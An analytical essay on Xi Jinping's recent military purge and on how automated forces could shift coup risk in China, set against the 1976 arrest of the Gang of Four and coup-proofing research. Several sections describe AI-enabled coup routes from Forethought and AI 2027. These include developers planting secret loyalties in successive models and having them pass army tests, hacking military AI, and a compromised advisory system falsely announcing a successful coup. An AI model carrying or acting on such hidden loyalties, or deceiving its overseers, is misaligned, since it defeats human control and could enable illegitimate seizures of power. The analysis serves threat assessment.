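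Wuthnow thinks this concentration of power is a weakness. Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 gave him several ways to monitor the army, including the Political Work Department, the military legal system and the discipline commission. Leaders of the first two have since fallen in the purge. The discipline commission could start protecting its own interests, and only Xi checks it from outside. Wuthnow writes that the purge has left the commission untouched, but Lin and colleagues count two of its leaders among the officers purged or potentially purged. If they are right, either Xi has an independent way to police his investigators or Zhang has been removing people he does not want there.

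Deng Xiaoping had trouble with the people who ran an earlier military purge. In the CSIS collection, John Culver of the Brookings Institution describes how General Yang Baibing and his half-brother Yang Shangkun, China's president, tried to push aside generals who had opposed using the army against the protesters in 1989. By mid-1992, six of the seven regional commands had new commanders and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. The Yangs had become Deng's rivals for control of the army, and they lost all their military posts later that year.

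### Security, fear or corruption control

The purge shows that Xi's officers could not stop him once he decided to act. He removed the army's top general, and there is no public evidence that any unit resisted. Lin and colleagues find that orders still pass down the chain of command, and that the PLA was more active around Taiwan and in the South China Sea in 2025 than in 2024. In Svolik's terms, Xi looks like an established autocrat.

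Wuthnow nevertheless sees a limit to Xi's authority. Xi can dismiss generals fairly easily, but he seems unable to make them behave as he wants. He had warned officers about corruption for a decade and had already made examples of two former CMC vice-chairmen, yet corruption spread among people he had promoted himself.

Some evidence suggests Xi fears his senior officers. After He Weidong's fall, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the only operational commanders left on the CMC, and *PLA Daily* accused them of challenging Xi's authority. Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a "red herring", since any senior officer could face one. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or interpreted Zhang's slow progress on military goals as disloyalty. Chong Ja Ian, a researcher at Carnegie China quoted by Antena 3, expects the campaign's future to depend more on how safe Xi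 feels than on how much corruption exists.

Xi started the purge with the missile force, but a leader whose main fear was a coup would probably have started with the troops closest to him. Of the PLA's five theatre commands, each responsible for fighting wars in a different region, the Southern one lost the most senior officers. Its headquarters is in Guangzhou, almost 1,900 kilometres from Beijing.

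Xi's appointments look more like protection against a coup. By February 2026 he had appointed new commanders to only two theatres, the Eastern, which faces Taiwan, and the Central, which includes Beijing. Both men came from the air force. An air force general near the capital has fewer old comrades in the ground units that a coup would need. But Xi may have chosen them simply because investigators had found fewer suspects in the air force than in the army or navy.

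Wuthnow argues that Xi mainly wanted to remove corrupt officers so that the army would be ready for war by its centenary in 2027. Wuthnow also tested the rumour that the purge was an attack on a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua. Of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list, 18 had served with He Weidong or in the same region, and ten had similar links to Miao, but most had no career link to either. Only four, including He and Miao themselves, had served in the Fujian army group where both men began their careers. Few of the others had notable links to Zhang Youxia.

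This is good evidence against one large faction explaining the whole purge. It is weaker evidence against fear as Xi's motive, because career records can't show friendships or private conversations, and Xi might suspect people who have never worked together. If bribery is as common as Christensen says, Xi could have removed almost any senior officer for it, so corruption explains why he was able to remove a particular general better than it explains why he chose that one.

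Xi's motive probably changed as the purge went on. Corruption in weapons buying best explains the Rocket Force cases, while Xi's fear is a more convincing explanation for the purge of Zhang Youxia, as Wuthnow partly accepts. Xi can be fearful and still secure, since acting on his suspicions before anyone has time to organise may be what keeps him secure.

The purge leaves Xi with worse information. Christensen warns that if the generals were purged partly for voicing realistic doubts about readiness for war, their successors will have a strong incentive to tell Xi only good news. Closer monitoring might catch officers who take bribes, but it would give honest ones another reason to keep quiet.

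### Whether AI played any part

No public evidence connects AI to any of the military removals. RSIS discusses DeepSeek and the falls of Li Shangfu, Wei Fenghe and Miao Hua, but does not claim that software helped catch the three men. Wuthnow attributes the investigations to discipline inspectors. He suggests that they may have started with lower-level aides and worked their way up to Liu and Zhang, a method that predates computers.

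The military's investigators work in secret, so they could have used AI to search bank or phone records without disclosing it. It would be a little surprising if none of them had done so by 2026. But faster searches would fall far short of giving Xi control over officers that he would otherwise lack.

Earlier purges also show how much Chinese leaders could do without AI. Deng and his rivals replaced nearly all the regional commanders within about three years, and Xi punished dozens of generals before large language models existed. The recent purge reached much higher than Xi's first, but Wuthnow suggests that Xi may have lacked the political capital to remove such senior officers earlier. Human discipline organs seem to have been enough to give Xi this much power over his generals, with no visible help from AI. This weakens the claim that AI is what entrenches him.

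AI might have been more useful to Xi before the purge, when he was deciding whom to promote. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of the 35 officers he had promoted to full general or admiral since 2020 appear to have come under investigation. Software that detected unexplained wealth might have warned him about some of them in time, but for most of those years the warnings would probably have gone through Miao Hua's department.

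## How automated forces could help a rival faction

A general who wanted to stop the purge of 2023–2026 would have needed other officers to join him, and any of them could have reported him to Xi. Automated forces could remove much of this protection for Xi, because a general would need fewer people who might back out, warn a friend or wait to see who was winning.

The nearest Chinese precedent is from October 1976, when a group of party and army leaders used a guard unit of human soldiers to arrest their main rivals in a single evening.

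### The arrest of the Gang of Four

Mao's death on 9 September 1976 left two groups competing to succeed him. The "Gang of Four" were his widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan. They had risen during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against much of his own party, and controlled most of the press. Their rivals were army veterans and officials who gathered around Hua Guofeng, the premier and the party's first vice-chairman.

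*Chinas Militär in der Kulturrevolution* (Scharping, 2001) reconstructs what happened from Chinese memoirs and biographies. The main strategist was Marshal Ye Jianying, a 79-year-old party vice-chairman who had helped found the Red Army. His most useful partner was Wang Dongxing, Mao's former bodyguard. Wang commanded the Central Guard Regiment (Unit 8341) and ran the administration of Zhongnanhai, the compound in Beijing where China's leaders live and work.

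On 6 October the Politburo Standing Committee was due to meet in Zhongnanhai to discuss Mao's papers and a mausoleum for him. Deaths and dismissals had left the committee with two plotters, Hua and Ye, and two of their targets, Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen. Hua and Ye waited in the room, while Wang Dongxing and some of his guards hid behind a screen. When Zhang came in, Hua read out a short arrest warrant and guards led Zhang away. They did the same to Wang Hongwen a little later. Other guards arrested Yao at the entrance and Jiang Qing at her home nearby. Geng Biao, a party official, took troops to occupy the state news agency and the central radio station.

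More people knew about the plot than this scene suggests. Scharping names about ten who knew the operational plan, and the Chinese literature lists another 29 who took part to some degree or supported the plan beforehand. Ten of the 19 full and candidate members of the Politburo knew something about the plot. Nineteen of the plotters and their supporters were soldiers, including three vice-chairmen of the CMC, the acting chief of the general staff and seven senior officers from the military regions.

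In Scharping's account, old ties united these people and mattered more than formal rank. Many had attended the same military academy in the 1920s or survived the Long March together. General Wang Zhen reportedly first proposed the arrests to Ye in the spring of 1976. Wang Zhen recruited Wang Dongxing because they had known each other for years. Hua joined late, after Ye promised to support him as party chairman. Ye moved between several homes and played Peking opera loudly to cover his conversations.

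The winners and their admirers wrote most of these sources. Scharping warns that such memoirs mix reporting with self-justification and convenient lapses of memory. In other accounts, Hua played a larger part in starting the plot.

The rest of the army accepted the arrests partly because so many of its leaders had approved them in advance. The Gang of Four had followers in the press, the universities and the urban militias, but very few in the army. Ye had also kept his influence over troop movements. According to Scharping, he cancelled an order from Mao's nephew to send a tank division into Beijing, though accounts differ on the date. The plotters gave their victory a lawful form that same night, when the Politburo met and unanimously named Hua chairman of the party and of the CMC. By the time most officers heard the news, the Gang of Four were in custody and Hua was chairman. Their supporters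 in Shanghai planned an armed uprising by the city's militia, but it never took place.

The arrests are an imperfect precedent for removing Xi, because the plotters settled who would succeed a dead leader, and one of them was already his chosen heir. Ye disliked the Gang of Four long before October. Although the plotters had most of the army's leaders on their side, they waited for Mao to die, in part because Ye feared Mao's resistance and the loyalty that Mao still inspired.

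### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Wang Dongxing's guards could not have defeated the whole army, but they didn't need to. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a theory of why small forces can win this way in his book *Seizing Power*. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, summarises the book in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

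Singh starts from the premise that soldiers dread fighting one another. Whatever an officer thinks of the government, he mainly wants to be on the winning side in a struggle. In normal times he expects his colleagues to defend the government, so he defends it too, and they defend it because they expect him to. This can keep a leader in power even if most officers dislike him.

Plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. They seize radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. To make this believable, they also occupy a few important buildings. Each hour without open opposition makes the claim more convincing. Another common tactic is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander may conclude that the others really have agreed.

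Officers' own preferences may matter little at that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander values being on the winning side at 10, or at 15 if the winner is the incumbent, whom he prefers, and values being on the losing side at −50. He does better by backing the plotters once he thinks their chance of success is above 52%. If he had no preference between the two sides, he would switch at 50%.

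Davidson argues that plotters with a tenth of the army could win even if most of the rest supported the incumbent. To resist, the majority would have to know it was a majority, but officers cannot safely ask one another whom they support during a coup. In China they cannot safely ask beforehand either, because Xi's purges have made it dangerous to criticise him. Even Xi may therefore not know how many officers would defend him. The same danger also makes it hard for his opponents to find each other.

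A faction with automated forces could skip the hardest part of this process because it would not have to persuade any soldiers to storm the first buildings. The rest of the army could also see that a force was obeying it. Davidson describes a constitutional crisis in which 10% of a country's military AI systems secretly obey a plotter and the other 90% do nothing. He thinks the 10% would be enough for the plotter to seize power.

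*AI 2027*, a fictional account of how advanced AI might develop over several years, suggests that military AI could be trained to stay out of a crisis when it is unclear who has lawful authority, leaving the matter to human soldiers. That would stop a plotter from using the systems trained this way. But if he secretly controlled a few systems without this training, the others would not intervene to stop him.

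### A commander with lawful access

Forethought describes several ways to turn military AI against a government. None of its scenarios is set in China, and no public source shows which official positions in China control which systems, so matching these methods to Chinese officials involves some guesswork.

In the simplest case, someone with the authority to command the machines orders them to act against the leader, and no tampering is needed. Forethought notes that military AI systems today follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for ensuring that the orders are legal. In China, the people best placed to do this would be a CMC vice-chairman, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, the commander of the theatre that includes Beijing, and the heads of the People's Armed Police and the leaders' bodyguard. Wang Dongxing headed the bodyguard in 1976. His guards were more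 useful than a much larger force outside the city because they could already enter the rooms where the targets would be.

A senior military post is not enough to resist Xi today, as Zhang Youxia's fall showed. Zhang would have needed a chain of officers to obey him over Xi. If he could have sent a few hundred armed machines from his own headquarters, he would have depended on far fewer people, though Xi could still have cut off his access to them first.

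Engineers could train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but this would protect Xi less than it might protect an elected president. The plotters of 1976 used a scheduled meeting, and Hua Guofeng, the party's first vice-chairman, read out a warrant. Software that checked whether an order came from the right office in the right form might well have approved the arrests. *“Smashing the Gang of Four” Revisited* argues from the participants' memoirs that Hua's side usurped power by military force, while the Gang of Four sought it through legitimate procedures. The party's official history says the reverse. A robot would have to determine which side was acting lawfully within minutes, using information from one of them. Forethought adds that officers could use AI to write justifications that would persuade the military systems to support them.

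### A loyalty planted by a developer or official

A plotter outside the chain of command could have the army's AI systems built with a secret loyalty to him. Forethought thinks executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to plant such a loyalty, although government officials, senior employees and foreign governments might too.

In Forethought's account, an executive could start the process years before an army buys anything. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Eventually the army buys drones or software that these AI systems designed. It may test the products thoroughly, but the AI systems would have designed them to pass, and the developer may understand them much better than the army's inspectors do.

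In April 2025, Forethought did not think anyone could easily plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent AI system. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Planting a loyalty would also have taken a lot of skilled work, which other employees would probably have noticed. Automating the research would remove those employees.

Outsiders would find it hard to see this happening. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and will give some staff privileged access. It warns that a company could accumulate power undetected in this way. The paper reviews American and European laws, and Chinese AI companies work under closer political supervision. But a party committee in a software company can't necessarily tell whether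 a model has a hidden aim.

A Chinese executive would still have trouble turning such a loyalty into power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI project has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Few Chinese officers would expect an executive who tried this to become general secretary, so on Singh's account they would have little reason to join him. He would have to rely almost entirely on the machines. He would be more dangerous as the partner of a general or Politburo member whom the elite could accept as leader.

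Officials who buy and test weapons would also make good partners for a rival faction. Investigators found extensive corruption in the army's equipment department. An inspector who takes bribes to approve poor equipment might take one to approve a drone without knowing what was wrong with it.

Someone with an official position might not need to bribe anyone. *AI 2027* explains that if an AI system must follow a chief executive's orders, he could order it to make its successor secretly loyal to him, and that this would probably be legal. A Chinese official in charge of a military AI programme might do something similar during a routine upgrade. Xi's best defence would be tools that reveal what a system is trying to do, which *AI 2027* notes would expose a hidden loyalty as well as any other hidden aim. But Xi could not operate these tools himself, so he would depend on experts to report the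 results truthfully.

### Intruders and military advisers

A faction could also hack into military systems that someone else had built and commanded. Forethought is concerned that a small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of the machines and take over others. The danger would be greatest if most of the machines ran on similar software, because they would then have the same flaws.

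In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Hacking tools have improved greatly since then. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find the flaws first, so an intruder would benefit most from having such a model when the defenders did not.

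Inside China, the PLA's Cyberspace Force or the Ministry of State Security would be most likely to have such an advantage, since both employ professional hackers. A foreign intelligence agency might also break in, and could cause chaos and perhaps bring Xi down. But Chinese officers would not accept a foreign agency as their government, so any lasting gain would go to a faction in Beijing that was ready to act.

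The last route requires no armed machines. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of senior officers who control the best hacking tools break into the system and make it tell everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody opposes them, and they take over the main government buildings.

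This is a modern version of Geng Biao's visit to the radio station, and in China it would suit whoever runs the army's command networks or supplies their software. An adviser could be more persuasive than a broadcast because it could tell each commander what his neighbours had supposedly decided. But everyone who hears a broadcast knows that the others have heard it too, and this shared knowledge makes officers expect others to give in. A commander who received a private message would have to guess what his colleagues had been told, and might discover the deception by telephoning one of them.

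Control over the advice Xi receives could help a rival earlier. Forethought suggests that secretly loyal systems could give misleading advice to their owner's opponents. If a plotter secretly controlled the software Xi used to look for plots, the software could leave the officers involved off its list of suspects, and Xi would underestimate the threat.

### Fewer plotters against better surveillance

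Surveillance makes each plotter more likely to give the plot away, while automation reduces the number of plotters. Suppose that *n* people are involved, that each has the same chance *q* of exposing the plot, and that these chances are independent of one another. The plot stays secret only if none of them exposes it, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

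The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for China or anywhere else.

| Number of plotters | Detection if *q* is 2% | Detection if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |

If a coup takes 30 people, then surveillance that raises *q* from 2% to 10% makes detection almost certain. If automation also reduces the number of plotters to three, the chance of detection drops to 27%, below the 45% it was before either change. To restore it to 45%, Xi would need surveillance that raises *q* to about 18%.

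The plot of 1976 gives a rough idea of *q*. Scharping counts 39 people who took part in it or supported it. The plot would have stayed secret less than 2% of the time if each of them had had a 10% chance of exposing it, and about 45% of the time if each had had a 2% chance. This suggests that old comrades can keep secrets rather well, though one success is weak evidence because plotters who are caught early seldom leave accounts. The generals of 2026 did not fight a revolution together, and after three years of purges any of them might suspect that a colleague who criticises Xi is testing him. A large conspiracy would be harder for them than it was for Ye, so a method that needs only three people would be more valuable to them.

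This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all the plotters used the same phone network and Xi's investigators had a 10% chance of breaking into it, they would be as likely to expose a plot of three people as a plot of 30, and automation would not help the plotters hide. *q* also depends on *n*. Plotters recruit the people they trust most first, so the thirtieth recruit is probably more likely to talk than the third, and a small plot would then be even safer than the table shows.

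Xi can also concentrate his investigators on the people most able to stage a coup. If he knows that three commanders control the machines around Beijing, he can have the investigators who would otherwise have watched 30 people watch only those three. If this raised each commander's chance of exposing a plot to 40%, he would detect 78% of three-person plots. He knows who his commanders are, but he would be much less likely to identify an engineer who had planted a loyalty in the machines or an intruder who held no official post.

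Machines also keep records that people do not. In *AI 2027*, members of the committee that controls America's most powerful AI can read each other's exchanges with it, so none of them can secretly ask it for help against the rest. Xi would probably want to read everyone else's records while keeping his own private. Whoever maintained the records could alter them, so he would have to trust that person too.

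### The Chinese coup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the one in which the United States slows down to make its AI safer includes a coup in China. This is a scenario, not evidence that such a coup is likely. *AI 2027* describes its method as working forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. This can show how one event might lead to another, but each step is a judgement, and the whole sequence is much less likely than any single step. If five steps were each 80% likely given the ones before, all five would happen about a third of the time.

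The story also assumes AI far beyond anything that exists. By the end of 2027, AI systems do all the AI research in China and the United States. A fictional Chinese company called DeepCent suspects that its best model does not share its makers' aims. Falling further behind the Americans would be too dangerous for the company and the party, so the party orders DeepCent to adopt a remedy that nobody has properly tested. In early 2028 both countries set up special economic zones in which AI systems can build a robot economy.

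A Chinese leadership in that position would have handed a large part of its economy, and perhaps its army, to machines without establishing that they were loyal. Those machines could be a danger even if no faction tried to seize power. Forethought similarly argues that plotters might take power with the help of an AI that only pretends to obey them, then lose power to it.

The same ending suggests why people who could seize power might not try. Several Americans in the story could make the most advanced AI obey them, but some have scruples, and others fear that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. Ambitious people in Beijing would have the same fears. Automation would reduce their fear of allies, because they would need fewer of them, but it would give them more reason to fear the AI.

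### How the replies change as automation spreads

China's forces are far from automated, which in 2026 is a very good reason to doubt that automated forces could help a rival faction. Its police robots mostly direct traffic, and no public evidence shows a military unit near Beijing that can fight without soldiers. But this objection will weaken as automation proceeds, and it could fail long before the whole army is automated. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. The automation of the units around Zhongnanhai matters most, and Beijing is unlikely to publish how far it has gone.

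Xi also decides who gets access to the machines. This should remain an advantage for him, because he can choose and watch five controllers more carefully than 500 officers. But each bad choice would do him more harm, and the purge suggests that he has often chosen badly. Choosing the right controllers would not protect him from someone who hacked the machines, or from a developer who had secretly built in a loyalty to someone else.

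Another reply is that the remaining humans could resist. Technicians could shut down the machines, distant garrisons could march on the capital, and officials could refuse to work for the new rulers. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. It had the weapons but could not run the country without other people's cooperation. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to change this, because a new ruler could replace anyone who refused. Of the three replies, this one weakens most as automation spreads from the army into government offices and the economy. Even before that, people resist only if they expect others to join them, and a faction that controlled broadcasts and military advice could make each person think no one else would.

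Human soldiers who heard a broadcast that Xi had fallen might stay in their barracks, as Singh's theory predicts, but machines that reliably obeyed him would keep fighting. A faction could not win them over by looking like the winner, so it would have to take control of them or reach Xi before he could give an order. Automating more of the army would therefore reduce the threat to Xi from generals who are good at persuading other generals, but increase the threat from anyone who can change whose orders the machines follow.

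## Who commands automated forces, and what each arrangement costs the leader

An automated force would carry out orders from whoever its designers had authorised. The designers could authorise the leader alone, require several officials to agree, or build separate forces for rival agencies. China already has something like each of these arrangements. The chairman responsibility system gives Xi personal command of the army, party rules call for collective leadership in the Politburo, and several agencies share the work of internal security.

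| Arrangement | Who can act | Who can block | Who can misuse the force | If the leader is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | The leader | Only technicians able to disable the machines | The leader, or anyone who obtains his credentials | The force stops, follows old orders or passes to a deputy |
| Several officials together | Any group large enough to approve an order | Any group large enough to withhold approval | Any group large enough to approve an order | The officials can still act without him |
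| Rival agencies with separate forces | Each agency head, with his own force | Another agency, by using its force | Each agency head, within the limits of his force | Each agency head chooses a side |

### Command by the leader alone

If Xi alone commanded the automated forces, no official could veto his orders. He could send machines to arrest a general at home without asking another officer to relay the order, and no soldier could warn the general.

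But one man could not run a large force alone. Suppose the automated units around Beijing needed 200 decisions a day about patrols, repairs and visitors. At three minutes each, these would take Xi ten hours, so he would have to leave most of them to deputies.

Xi has this problem with his human army too. In *Xi Can Never Trust His Own Military*, Deng Yuwen (2026) argues that the chairman responsibility system centralises control under Xi but still leaves him reliant on his vice-chairmen's expertise. These deputies can build their own networks and power bases, which weakens his direct control.

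Xi may be trying to manage without such deputies. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the CMC cannot function as a party committee with only two members, and that Xi could refill it at a single plenum. The October 2026 plenum did not refill it. Lim suggests that Xi may accept the damage to military readiness in exchange for political reliability. Alternatively, Xi may see the commission as increasingly ceremonial because he now commands through his personal staff. If he commanded machines the same way, a few secretaries and technicians would turn his wishes into instructions, and any of them could alter an instruction or send a false one.

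The designers would also have to decide what the machines should do if they lost contact with Xi. The plotters who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 cut the telephone lines to his holiday home in Crimea. If the machines stopped when they lost contact, plotters could disarm Xi's guard by cutting his communications. If the machines kept following his last instructions, they might hold off the plotters, but they might also attack troops coming to rescue him. If command passed automatically to a deputy, the deputy would gain a reason to cut Xi off. Xi's death would raise the same choice, except that he could not return to correct a mistake.

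### Approval by several officials

Suppose instead that five officials serve under the leader, and that the machines act only when a set number of those officials approve an order. If one approval is enough, any one official can misuse the force, and blocking the leader takes all five. If three approvals are required, any three officials can misuse the force and any three can block the leader. If all five must approve, misuse takes all five, and any one official can block the leader.

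In general, if the rule requires *k* approvals, any *k* officials can misuse the force and any 6 − *k* can block its use. Requiring one more approval means a plotter has to recruit one more official, but it also means one fewer official has to refuse in order to stop the leader. Rules that better protect the leader against a rival therefore make it easier for the elite to veto his orders.

The table adds invented probabilities. Each official has a 10% chance of being willing to join a plot and a 10% chance of refusing an order from the leader, and each decides independently of the others.

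| Approvals required | Officials who can misuse the force | Officials who can block it | Chance that enough would join a plot | Chance that enough would refuse the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

The leader is most likely to need the force when officials are most reluctant to use it, which makes requiring three approvals a weaker compromise than it looks. If each official's chance of refusing rises to 30% in a crisis, the chance of a block rises to 16% when three of the five must approve and to 83% when all five must. Officials would also watch one another, so one refusal might lead to several more.

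Xi could require his approval for every order in addition to the officials' approval. The officials could then never lawfully turn the force against him, but they could still block his orders, and the force would be useless if anyone cut him off from it. To keep it usable in his absence, he would have to let the officials act without him, which would again allow them to act against him.

The rule for stopping an operation could differ from the rule for starting one. If any one of the five officials could halt the machines, a mistaken attack might end quickly. But a plotter would then need only one of them to disarm the leader's guard during an arrest.

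Xi might weaken the veto by keeping the power to replace any official who refused. This would probably make the officials very obedient in quiet times. In an emergency, a replacement might arrive too late, and he could act only if the machines accepted his credentials. Whoever managed the list of authorised officials could also replace loyal ones with plotters, so that person might matter more than any of the five officials.

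Forethought recommends a rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It designed the rule for democracies, where it would constrain a president as well as his generals. Xi would have good reason to apply it to his generals, but applying it to himself would mean sharing the military authority he has spent years concentrating in the chairman's office.

### Rival forces that check each other

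A leader can also protect himself by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed or intelligence bodies that can check one another. In *6+1 Questions*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin (2021) describes a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which she compiled from more than 2,200 sources. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command.

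De Bruin also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Rival forces can obstruct a coup because their commanders seldom meet, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. But De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, concluded that such counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new ruler to disband or demote them because they are a threat to him.

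Counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin's 2018 article found that it was not associated with fewer attempts, according to Hamilton College, where she teaches. Her later book found that the risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a leader created a new counterweight. This may be because soldiers resent the new rival, or because leaders create new forces when they already expect a coup. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the second explanation.

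The type of force also seems to matter. The risk of a coup attempt was higher after the creation of popular militias or intelligence services, but De Bruin found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone both created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard, and the army and police overthrew him in 1966.

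A counterweight could make a leader safer or less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his annual risk of losing power is 2%. If a counterweight halves the success rate, his risk falls to 1%. But if it also provokes enough resentment to raise the chance of an attempt above 8%, his risk rises above the original 2%.

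An armed counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war, according to De Bruin. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup in 1963 with one in 1965 that escalated into civil war. In a doctoral dissertation, Jonathan Powell finds that coup-proofing, a wider set of measures that leaders take against coups, does prevent them. However, authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had coup-proofed heavily and still faced a high risk of a coup.

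China seems to rely less on armed counterweights to the military than it once did. De Bruin looks for such counterweights among forces outside military command, and the People's Armed Police has been entirely under that command since 2018. Xi may therefore have lost some of the protection that a separately commanded force could give him.

De Bruin's findings come from human forces and may not carry over well to automated ones. Many members of a 5,000-person guard fear what a new ruler would do to them, and a plotter would find it hard to reassure them all. Robots have no jobs to lose, so if one commander controlled 5,000 of them, the plotter would have to convince only him that he would keep his post. Engineers could program the robots to resist any seizure of power, but the robots would have to recognise one. That could be difficult if the plotters had official authorisation, as those of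 1976 did with a warrant from the premier.

### Separate agencies and what they know

Keeping agencies apart can make them worse at controlling the public. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, calls this the "coercive dilemma", in which a ruler cannot fully protect himself against both his elite and the public. To guard against his elite, he needs several competing security agencies with staff from narrow social groups. These agencies will have much worse information about ordinary people than a single, well-coordinated agency with staff from across society, which is what he needs to guard against the public.

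Greitens studied the secret police in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, and interviewed more than 140 people, including former political prisoners and intelligence officials. From 1955, Taiwan's National Security Bureau coordinated its internal security. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos had several overlapping agencies and no body to coordinate them. According to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's interview with Greitens, state violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s but rose steadily under Marcos. She argues that fragmented agencies lack the information to arrest selected opponents early, and their staff have more reason to escalate violence.

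In *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, Greitens (2013) found, to her surprise, that the rulers most afraid of their people end up using less violence against them, because they build agencies that watch people closely enough to stop opposition before it grows. Rulers design their agencies to meet the main threat they see when they take power, and find the design hard to change later. Some manage it, as Chile did in 1977 when it moved from competing agencies to a single coordinated one.

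AI might ease this dilemma. Separate agencies could keep their own armed units but search the same databases, so the ruler would lose less information when they competed. Robots have no class or ethnic ties, so a ruler who used them would have less need to recruit guards from a narrow group. But the people who ran the shared databases would hold some of the power he had tried to divide.

Minxin Pei thinks, in Weber's summary, that the party deliberately keeps several security agencies so that China's leaders don't have to rely on one agency and one stream of information. Having several gives the leaders a fuller picture and lets them exploit turf wars to keep any one agency from becoming too powerful. A police chief hiding a plot would have to worry that state security officers had noticed it.

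Suppose three agencies work independently and each has a 50% chance of discovering a plot. The chance that at least one discovers it is 87.5%. If Xi merged them into one agency that was no better at finding plots than each had been, the chance would fall to 50%. A merged agency might well be better because it could combine what each had known, but if its chief joined the plot, Xi would have nobody else to warn him.

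Live camera footage could also help Xi check on his security agencies, but only if they do not control it. If the police run the cameras and their software selects which images reach him, he still depends on the police for what he sees of the city.

### Shared models and shared suppliers

Chinese cities and provinces have bought surveillance technology from different companies, and Weber reports that the resulting systems do not always work together. Even within one city, police software often cannot exchange data with other city services. The party has spent about 15 years trying to connect these systems to achieve "one-screen governance", in which officials can see everything in one place. Integration would make the police more efficient, but it would remove an accidental protection, because faults and intruders cannot easily spread between systems that cannot exchange data.

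The police and the army may also come to depend on the same AI models. Police can use DeepSeek's models to search camera footage, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a PLA procurement request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. These examples don't show that the police and the army use the same copy of a model or that anyone could control both. The military unit also may not have received what it requested.

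DeepSeek has released many of its models for anyone to download, so each agency can run its own copy. A hacker who altered the police copy would not alter the army's. But both copies would contain any loyalty that a developer had hidden in the original model, as well as any unintentional flaw.

Suppose a rival needs to control the forces of two of three agencies, and has a 10% chance of compromising each agency's system. If the systems are independent, his chance of controlling at least two is about 2.8%. If all three use the same model and share the flaw he exploits, his chance rises to 10%. The agencies would still have different names, offices and commanders, so Xi might not realise how much protection he had lost.

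A shared model could also undermine Pei's other reason for having several agencies. If each agency used the same model to assess a general's loyalty, Xi could receive three reports with the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers. China has enough AI companies to do this, but two of them might build their products on the same downloadable model, in which case their systems would not be independent. Systems from different suppliers are also harder to coordinate in a war, so Xi would have to give up some military efficiency to protect himself from a coup, as rulers who kept rival human forces have often done.

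### Chinese military writing on human command

Official military writing in China insists that people must stay in command. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported a *PLA Daily* article saying that AI should remain a "tool guided by human judgment". The article argued that AI can analyse data, run simulations and help with planning, but lacks the self-awareness to replace a commander.

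Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how common this message is. He searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for particular words and phrases. The number of articles with explicit statements that human commanders have the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so articles with this message increased somewhat faster than AI coverage overall.

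*PLA Daily* usually argues that commanders must stay in charge because only a human can bear responsibility for war, and seldom because commanders represent the party. Lim found that operational language, about commanders and battlefields, outnumbered language about party control by more than 20 to one. He warns against reading too much into this, because an article defending the commander's authority may also be meant to protect professional officers from political interference. The newspaper belongs to the CMC, so it shows what the commission allows in print, which may not be what officers believe.

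Sole command by Xi would be compatible with this doctrine, which requires a human to make the final decision but does not specify which human. A drone force that acted only on Xi's personal order would comply, but would bypass every officer whose judgement *PLA Daily* calls irreplaceable.

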